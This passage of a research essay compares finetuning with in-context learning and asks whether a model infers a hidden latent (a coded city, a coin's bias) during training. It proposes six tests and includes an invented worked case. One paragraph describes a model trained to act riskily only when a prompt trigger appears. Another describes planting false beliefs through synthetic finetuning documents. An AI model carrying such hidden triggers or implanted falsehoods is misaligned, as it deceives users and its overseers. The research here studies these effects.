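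However, Chan and colleagues found that a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters generalised partly by rules, even from examples in its prompt. A model with 7 billion parameters did so less, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity to the examples. Training a small transformer on sequences that required rules also led it to generalise by rules from its prompt. The preference for similarity is therefore not a fixed property of in-context learning, and it may be weak in current models. The researchers did not test how language models generalise from their weights, because that would have meant retraining them on controlled data.

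### Learning a grammar from the same strings

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on the same examples from artificial languages. The sentences are strings of symbols, and the latent is their grammar, which is never stated. In one language, the grammar fills one slot with either "9 8 7" or "8 7" and another with either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and higher-level rules determine the order of the slots.

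The researchers tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They either finetuned each model on between 1 and 1,024 strings or put as many of those strings as would fit in its prompt. For each method they used the best setting they found, trying up to 50 passes over the data for finetuning and up to 16 repetitions of the examples for prompting.

To compare finetuning with in-context learning, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the model assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones that differed by a single edit, such as "9 9 7" in place of "9 8 7". They scored this by AUC, the chance that a random grammatical string gets a lower loss than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Comparing the model's loss on new strings directly would have been unfair, because the two methods change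 the prompt and the weights in different ways.

With enough examples, such as 512 strings, every finetuned model scored above 0.99. Prompted models' scores varied much more. With up to 32 strings, which fit in every model's context window, their average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. In most models, finetuning scored higher than prompting and the gap grew with more examples, though prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

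Finetuning taught the models the original grammar better than in-context learning did, but this lead disappeared when the researchers changed the grammar. They tested the models on five other languages, each further from the original than the last. The two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the closest language.

Ghosh and colleagues compared how finetuned and prompted models generalise by checking whether they had high or low loss on the same test strings. The correlation between their losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The choice of symbols also affected prompted models more than finetuned ones. Prompted models did worst when the language used tokens they had barely seen in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same.

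These results make it less likely that finetuning did better than in-context learning in *Connecting the Dots* only because it had more documents. But the models only had to recognise strings of the kind they had trained on, and were not asked to state a rule of the grammar. That task is closer to predicting a new distance than to naming the city.

### How firmly a model holds what it has learned

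A model may use a claim but stop relying on it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For finetuning, they used 40,000 varied documents (about 20 million tokens) that assumed the claim was true, mixed with ordinary web text.

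Finetuning and prompting both led the model to apply the claims in situations that did not mention them, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. But prompted models often abandoned a claim when the researchers told them to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against it for four turns. Finetuned models usually kept their claims, except for some that contradicted basic science or history.

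This comparison is far from data-matched. In a further test, the researchers filled the prompt with 20 example exchanges, eight of them about the false claim. The exchanges strengthened the model's belief, but it stayed weaker than after finetuning. The prompted model still has the original fact in its weights and can fall back on it when challenged. But the model has no earlier belief about City 50337, so the result is better evidence about replacing knowledge than about learning a latent.

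Training can change how a model treats claims in its prompt and partly close the gap between in-context learning and finetuning. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim in the prompt before each document. They then put a claim the model had never seen in the prompt and measured how often it acted on the claim without citing the prompt. The rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because it tended to say where it got the information. Under pressure, the trained model still abandoned the claim more often than models finetuned on a single claim.

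### What could explain the difference

| Study | What the model had to learn | Same examples for both methods? | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | Facts and rules that the examples imply | No, finetuning had many more | Finetuning |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Consequences of stated facts | Yes, or fewer in the prompt | Prompting |
| Ghosh and colleagues | A grammar that the examples imply | Yes | Finetuning, but level on changed grammars |
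| Slocum and colleagues | Stated false claims | No, finetuning had many more | Similar in use, finetuning under challenge |

Besides their datasets of facts, Lampinen and colleagues used an invented operation resembling a derivative, in which, for instance, bˣ becomes xᵇ, to test the effect of the number of examples directly. They deliberately made the operation unfamiliar, citing *Connecting the Dots* as evidence that a model can attach a new symbol to a process it already knows. With few examples, prompting did better. As the number grew, the prompted model's score stayed roughly flat while the finetuned model's improved. The grammar results show a similar trend. The number of examples therefore helps explain why finetuning does well on rules, but it can't explain the reversal curse, which persisted even with 40,000 documents.

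The variety of documents has a more limited effect. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they applied the claim less in indirect ones. Paraphrases also didn't help models reverse a fact in Berglund and colleagues' experiments, though every paraphrase of a tested fact kept the original order. Variety seems to help when it connects a fact to other knowledge or states the fact in the missing order. These experiments compare finetuned models with each other, so the idea that variety explains the difference between finetuning and prompting remains a conjecture.

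The best-supported explanation is the direction of the question. When Berglund and colleagues changed only the direction, accuracy fell from 96.7% to almost zero, and adding the reversed sentences to the training data largely removes the failure. "Which city is City 50337?" starts from the code, as the model did when it predicted distances. Most questions in *Connecting the Dots* therefore avoid the reversal that made finetuning look so bad on the celebrity questions. This explains why finetuning didn't fail there, but not why prompting failed.

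Unfamiliar words may partly explain that. Nonsense names lowered the prompted model's scores in one study, and rarely seen tokens did so in another. The city codes and six-letter function names in *Connecting the Dots* were also meaningless strings. Nobody has repeated its tasks with more familiar names to test this explanation.

The remaining possible explanation is that the results depend on whether the text states the fact or only implies it. A prompted model can answer a question about a stated fact by finding one or two sentences, but it has to combine many examples to identify a city or a coin's bias. Finetuning can accumulate that evidence over many updates. This explanation fits most of the results, but none of these studies varies only whether the fact is stated while keeping the model, the amount of text and the direction of the question the same. The invented derivative is also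 evidence against a simple version of the explanation, because its rule was only implied and prompting still did better when there were few examples.

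## Tests that tell the three views apart

Researchers have studied prompted examples, steering vectors and two-hop questions in different models with different data, which makes the results hard to combine. Running six tests on a single finetuned model would distinguish the three views better. The table shows how the tests apply to City 50337.

| Test | Training-time inference | Answer-time inference | Existing concept | Status |
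|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Put more and more training examples in the prompt | Score can stay below the finetuned score | Score should reach the finetuned score, unless finetuning improved inference | Same as training-time inference | Partly run |
| 2. Give the finetuned model examples about a new name | Model can fail | Model should do at least as well as it does from memory | Model can fail | Proposal |
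| 3. Look for the random errors in the training examples | Errors need not reappear | Errors should reappear | Errors need not reappear | Proposal |
| 4. Change the activations at the name's tokens | All answers change together | Recalled distances resist the change | All answers change together, even with activations taken from the word "Tokyo" | Partly run |
| 5. Follow the model through finetuning | New distances improve first, or together with naming | Training distances improve first, naming later | New distances and naming improve together | Proposal |
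| 6. Measure how much the model has to store | A few bits per name | Many examples per name | A few bits per name | Run only on two-hop questions |

Training-time inference and the existing-concept view predict the same results on most tests because, in both, the gradient updates picked out Paris. Tests 4 and 5 are the most likely to separate them, especially if the model has no existing concept for the latent, such as an unnamed point in the Pacific.

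### Test 1: more examples in the prompt

This test needs an open model with a long context window, so that researchers can finetune it on the documents and also fit them all in its prompt. They would give the unfinetuned model k documents about one city, with k ranging from 1 to all 5,045, and ask which city the code stands for. For each k, the model would answer once immediately and once after written reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* tests only three prompt sizes, up to 200 documents, and doesn't use written reasoning.

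The plot should also show the best possible score. For a coin that lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, an observer who makes the best use of the flips picks the right bias 65% of the time after 10 flips, 88% after 100 and almost always after 1,500. For cities, a second limit would account for the model's imperfect knowledge of geography. Researchers could ask the model how far each candidate city is from the known cities, run an ordinary statistical fit on its estimates, and measure how often the fit finds the right city.

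It would count against answer-time inference if the model comes close to this second ceiling with written reasoning but stays far below its finetuned score when it answers immediately. If the model reaches its finetuned score with immediate answers, answer-time inference remains possible, but the model could still have stored the city during finetuning.

A low curve can be misleading if the prompt format is unsuitable or the model handles long prompts badly. As a simple control, researchers can ask for a distance stated in one of the prompted documents. If the model can't find it, its failure to name the city is weak evidence about its ability to infer. Researchers should also try at least two formats, such as past conversations and a list of records.

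### Test 2: new names for the finetuned model

Test 1 uses the original model, but finetuning may have taught the model to infer latents from examples. To check, researchers would invent a new code, such as City 20418, let it stand for a city not hidden in the finetuning data, and include k distances for it in a prompt to both the original and finetuned models.

If the finetuned model names City 50337 correctly 56% of the time but almost never identifies the new city, even with thousands of distances in its prompt, it probably does not identify City 50337 from recalled distances. If it identifies the new city much more often than the original model does, finetuning improved its ability to infer a city from distances, and the original model's failures are no longer evidence against answer-time inference.

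The new city has to be about as famous as the old ones, since the models do badly on less famous places. It also shouldn't be one of the original five, because a finetuned model may favour those whatever the prompt contains. More seriously, finetuning on one narrow task can damage a model's ability to use its prompt. The control question from Test 1 would reveal severe damage, and mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data might prevent it.

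### Test 3: the errors in the training examples

The distances in *Connecting the Dots* include random errors, which a model can reproduce only if it remembers them. For example, one document gives the distance from City 50337, which is Paris, to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres, when it is really 11,650. A model has a reason to favour the wrong figure only if it remembers the document, because knowing that City 50337 is Paris would not lead it to that error.

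Let eᵢ be the error in the training distance from known city i, and let êᵢ be the error in the model's own answer, both measured from the true distance. Then

β = Σᵢ eᵢêᵢ / Σᵢ eᵢ²

is close to 0 if the model's answers ignore the errors in the documents and close to 1 if they reproduce them. The training errors have a standard deviation of about 120 kilometres. If the model's other errors have a standard deviation of 400, the standard error of β over 2,500 distances (500 for each of the five codes) is about

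400 / (120 × √2,500) ≈ 0.07

so even fairly weak recall would be detectable.

Even if the model stored each distance only to the nearest 1,000 kilometres, β would still be close to 1 on average, because the errors would change what some distances round to. If β is close to 0, the model seems to lack the individual examples that answer-time inference requires. Even if it stored smoothed distances in which the errors had averaged out, the gradient updates would already have done part of the inference, because averaging out the errors requires combining documents.

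A high β is less informative, because a model can store both the city and the errors. The test can also miss memories that appear only in response to the original wording, particularly if the five phrasings of a question had different errors. With an open model, researchers could compare the loss on each training document with the loss on a copy that has the same wording but a freshly drawn error. A lower loss on the original would show that the model had memorised something about its error.

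Coins needs a different dataset for this test because its documents repeat the same few texts and nothing identifies an individual flip for the model to remember. Giving every flip a serial number would fix this.

### Test 4: changing the activations at the name

The prompt for this test should put the code before the question: "City 50337 is the code for a place. What do people eat there?" In these language models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the text before it, so the activations at the code's tokens are the same whatever question follows. Researchers would replace those activations, one layer at a time, with the activations for City 76881, which stands for Tokyo. They would then ask about the city, its country, its food and its distance from Santiago.

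In the earliest layers, this swap just replaces one name with another, so all the answers should change on any view. In a more informative version, researchers would subtract the model's usual activations for "Paris" from those for "Tokyo" and add the difference at the tokens of City 50337. If finetuning linked the code to the existing concept of Paris, every answer should change to fit Tokyo, and the distance from Santiago should rise from about 11,650 to about 17,200 kilometres. If the model recalls stored distances, that answer should stay near 11,800 even if the name of the city changes. If finetuning built a new representation of the place, swapping the codes should change the answers, but adding the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris" might not.

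The layer in which Paris first appears also matters. If the code's tokens already represent Paris in an early layer, the model has had few layers in which to recall distances and combine them. If Paris appears only in late layers, the model has had more layers in which to infer it when asked.

In the closest existing experiment, Wang and colleagues trained vectors for a code or function name but left the model's own weights unchanged, so they did not test what a finetuned model had stored. A strong enough push towards Tokyo might override whatever the model would otherwise have used. Researchers should therefore also remove the Paris component without adding anything, and check whether all the answers fail together.

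The same paper gives another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a single fixed vector just before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present, produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the training task. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changed which earlier tokens the model attended to. A vector can therefore affect behaviour by directing the model to information elsewhere. In Test 4, a vector at the code's tokens might work by triggering the recall of stored examples, as answer-time inference requires.

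### Test 5: following the model through finetuning

Finetuning on Locations takes roughly 790 updates, so saving the weights every 20 updates gives about 40 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the error on training distances, the error on distances to new cities, β from Test 3, and the probability the model assigns to "Paris" when asked for the city.

If the model memorises first, it should learn to reproduce the training distances, including any errors in them, before it can predict distances to new cities equally well. It should get better at naming the city only once it can recall enough examples. If the updates link the code to an existing concept of Paris, the model should improve at predicting new distances and naming the city together, because both depend on that link. If the updates build a new representation of the place, the model might predict new distances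 well for some time before it can name the city.

A sudden jump in naming can come from gradual learning, so it doesn't show that the model suddenly made an inference. Suppose that each update raises the log-odds of "Paris" by 0.02. The probability then takes about 460 updates to climb from 1% to 99%, and it spends about half of them below 9% or above 91%. Someone who recorded only the most probable answer would see it change at a single checkpoint and miss the steady growth in log-odds.

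Naming may also lag behind prediction for reasons unrelated to the latent. Finetuning on distances can make a model answer every question with a number, so researchers would need multiple-choice questions to find out whether it can name the latent. The study of OLMo3 by Wen and colleagues also compared checkpoints, but from the model's original training, so it doesn't show the order in which prediction and naming appear during finetuning.

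### Test 6: how much the model has to store

Different ways of answering a question require different amounts of storage. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) used this difference to study how transformers answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" They relied on Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that well-trained transformers can store up to about 2 bits of facts per parameter.

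With 1,000 people and 17 relations, each answer is one of 1,000 people and takes about 10 bits. Leaving out the storage for names, the possibilities are:

| How the model answers | Facts to store | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises every two-hop answer | 289,000 | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Stores each single fact once and uses it for both hops | 17,000 | 170,000 | 85,000 |
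| Stores each single fact twice, in earlier and later layers | 34,000 | 340,000 | 170,000 |

Because a forward pass can't return to an earlier layer, a model that answers immediately seems to need two copies of each fact, one for the first hop and one for the second.

Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers (250,000 to 15 million parameters) from scratch on invented profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. For each way of answering, they calculated how much information a model with the observed loss must have stored, then checked which result came closest to 2 bits per parameter.

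The best fit was that the models stored each fact twice. Their answers to new questions supported this, because they could combine two facts only if each had appeared in the same position in another two-hop question during training. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the results were closer to what storing each fact once would produce. With four relations instead of 17, some small models got stuck memorising every two-hop answer and could not answer new questions, although composing facts would have needed less storage. Linear probes for the intermediate person could not distinguish these models from those that composed facts.

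The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. On single-fact questions, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, but the researchers tested the 2-bit limit and the way of answering at the same time.

Applying the method to hidden facts is a proposal. Identifying one city out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Distances between 2,000 and 20,000 kilometres, rounded to the nearest hundred, have about 180 possible values, so each takes up to 7.5 bits and 500 take about 3,700 bits. The test works only when storage is scarce, and a model with billions of parameters could easily hold the distances for the five codes in Locations, which take under 20,000 bits. With 10,000 codes, the cities would need about 50,000 parameters and the distances about 19 million, in addition to whatever stores the geography.

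Limited storage could also change the result. A model too small to memorise the distances may find the city instead, while an ordinary finetuned model with enough storage memorises them. But the models that got stuck show that a small model can also fail to find the compact solution. Either way, the result might not hold for a large model.

### Why influence functions do not settle it

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if researchers removed one training document and retrained the model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine-learning models in 2017. If removing the Santiago document would make the model less likely to answer "Paris", that might suggest the model is recalling that document.

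For a model trained on n documents, removing document s changes the score f(x) for question x by about

(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₛ

where ℓₛ is the loss on that document and H records the curvature of the average loss. For the coin predictor with one weight, trained on 1,200 heads and 300 tails, this has a simple value. Removing one heads lowers the predicted probability of heads by 0.2/1,500, or about 0.00013, and removing one tails raises it by 0.8/1,500, or about 0.00053.

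A different program could store all 1,500 flips in a list and count them whenever someone asks for the probability. Removing one heads changes its answer from 1,200/1,500 to 1,199/1,499, which is also a drop of about 0.00013. The two programs have practically the same influences, although the first made its inference during training and keeps no individual flips, while the second makes its inference when asked.

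On each of the three views, removing enough distances from the training data would also weaken the answer "Paris". Influence functions can show that the answer depends on documents about City 50337 rather than on a general habit of naming Paris, but they can't show what form the evidence takes in the weights. They need to be combined with a test such as Test 3, which checks whether the individual examples are still stored.

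### Measuring prompts and weights in the same bits

A preprint from October 2026 offers a common scale for the two methods. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure how many bits some data save a model when it predicts a held-out answer, whether the data are in its prompt or in its finetuned weights:

gain = log₂(probability of the correct answer with the data / probability without it)

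If finetuning raises the probability of "Paris" from 1/64 to 1/2, the gain is 5 bits. The preprint proves that the average gain has three parts:

average gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The bits stored are the information about the answer in the prompt or the weights. Prior repair is the gain from better general habits, such as naming a famous city instead of refusing, so even data that reveal nothing about City 50337 can produce it. Decoding loss is what the model loses by using the stored information badly.

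This is useful for Test 1. When all the training data fit in the prompt and the model's internal record of the prompt preserves them, no information is missing, so any advantage of finetuning is at most the prompted model's decoding loss. For GPT-2 with passages of Shakespeare in its prompt, Chlon and Huang found an advantage of 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. They attribute it to prior repair that the prompted model failed to make, so it is not evidence that the model inferred a hidden fact during finetuning.

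The equation can't distinguish inference during training from inference at answer time, because it follows from a line of algebra and holds for any model that gives probabilities, however the model works inside. The number of bits stored is also the same in both cases. If the answer is one of 1,000 equally likely cities, weights that store "Paris" contain about 10 bits of information about the answer, and so do weights that store enough distances to identify Paris. In a related concession, the preprint's appendix says that when the data fit in the prompt, storage usually doesn't distinguish prompting from ordinary high-precision finetuning, and the difference lies in decoding.

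A low score in bits can also hide something a model has learned. The GPT models trained on a 0.8 coin gave heads a probability of about 0.97, so each flip costs

0.8 × log₂(1/0.97) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.03) ≈ 1.05 bits

compared with 1 bit for a model that treats the coin as fair and 0.72 for one that knows the true bias. The finetuned models therefore did worse than if they had learned nothing, on this scale, because they were overconfident. Yet they had learned which side the coin favoured.

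Chlon and Huang also give rules for predicting whether prompting or finetuning will do better, but the rules require knowing exactly how the data are generated. On a transformer of about 104,000 parameters trained on simple regression problems, the rules yielded a prediction in 25 of 64 comparisons, and all 25 were correct. A second method, which doesn't require this knowledge, compares prompting and finetuning one question at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough, with at most a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion. Stopping early could save money on the long prompts in Tests 1 and 2. But the method assumes that the questions are independent, and repeated questions about five hidden cities are not. Chlon and Huang's main experiments don't include finetuning a model on indirect evidence and then asking it for the latent.

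### A worked case with two coins

The results in this case are invented. Researchers finetune an open model on 1,500 flips each of two coins, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Each flip has a serial number. They repeat this 100 times with new names and new flips, then ask each finetuned model whether each coin lands heads 70 or 80 times in 100. The models are right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

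| Test | Invented result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All 1,500 flips of one coin in the original model's prompt | 61% correct immediately, 97% with written reasoning | The prompt holds enough information, but a single forward pass can't use it well |
| 2. 1,500 flips of a new coin in the finetuned model's prompt | 63% correct immediately | Finetuning barely improved inference |
| 3. Recall of flips of the 0.8 coin that landed tails | Average probability of tails is 0.201 for these flips and 0.200 for unused serial numbers | No sign that the model recalls individual flips |
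| 4. Activations copied from "a coin that lands heads 80% of the time" to the 0.7 coin's name | Stated bias and predicted flips both change in 81% of runs | The name leads to a concept the model already had |
| 5. Checkpoints over 3,000 updates | Predictions separate the coins by update 600, stated biases by update 1,800 | The model learned to predict before it could state the bias |
| 6. Finetuning limited to 80 bits | 87% correct | The model doesn't need to store many flips |

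The scores on Tests 1 and 2 are far apart. Even after finetuning, the model is right only 63% of the time when every flip is in its prompt, so inference from recalled flips can hardly explain a score of 88%. At least 25 percentage points would have to come from the gradient updates.

Test 3 makes the case stronger. An ideal observer needs about 100 flips to be right 88% of the time. If the model recalled a random 100 of the 1,500 flips perfectly and otherwise relied on the bias, its average probability of tails for flips that landed tails would be

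0.2 + (100/1,500) × 0.8 ≈ 0.253

With about 30,000 such flips across the 100 runs, researchers could easily tell 0.253 from 0.201.

For Test 6, the researchers train only 40 numbers and round each to one of four values, so together they can store at most 80 bits. Chlon and Huang used the same approach with limits of 2 to 16 bits. A flip takes about 0.88 bits to store for the 0.7 coin and 0.72 for the 0.8 coin, so 80 bits hold about 50 flips of each. An ideal observer with 50 flips is right only 80% of the time. The limited model is right 87% of the time, which suggests that it stored a summary of the flips, such as the share of heads, rather than the flips themselves. This result doesn't prove that ordinary finetuning, with far more room, does the same.

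These results would be strong evidence against answer-time inference, but they would distinguish less clearly between the other two views. Test 4 suggests that the name ends up linked to an existing concept of a biased coin, but Test 5 suggests that this link wasn't there from the start. The best explanation would be that the updates first made the model more likely to predict heads and only later connected this tendency to something the model could put into words.

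Different results on Tests 2 and 3 would change the conclusion about answer-time inference. Suppose the finetuned model identified new coins 90% of the time and gave tails an average probability of 0.6 on flips that landed tails, as it would if it recalled half of all flips. It could then recall flips and infer a bias from them, so answer-time inference could explain its whole score. If it identified new coins just as well but showed no recall of individual flips, finetuning would have taught it to infer a bias from examples, but it wouldn't seem to have the training flips available when it answers.
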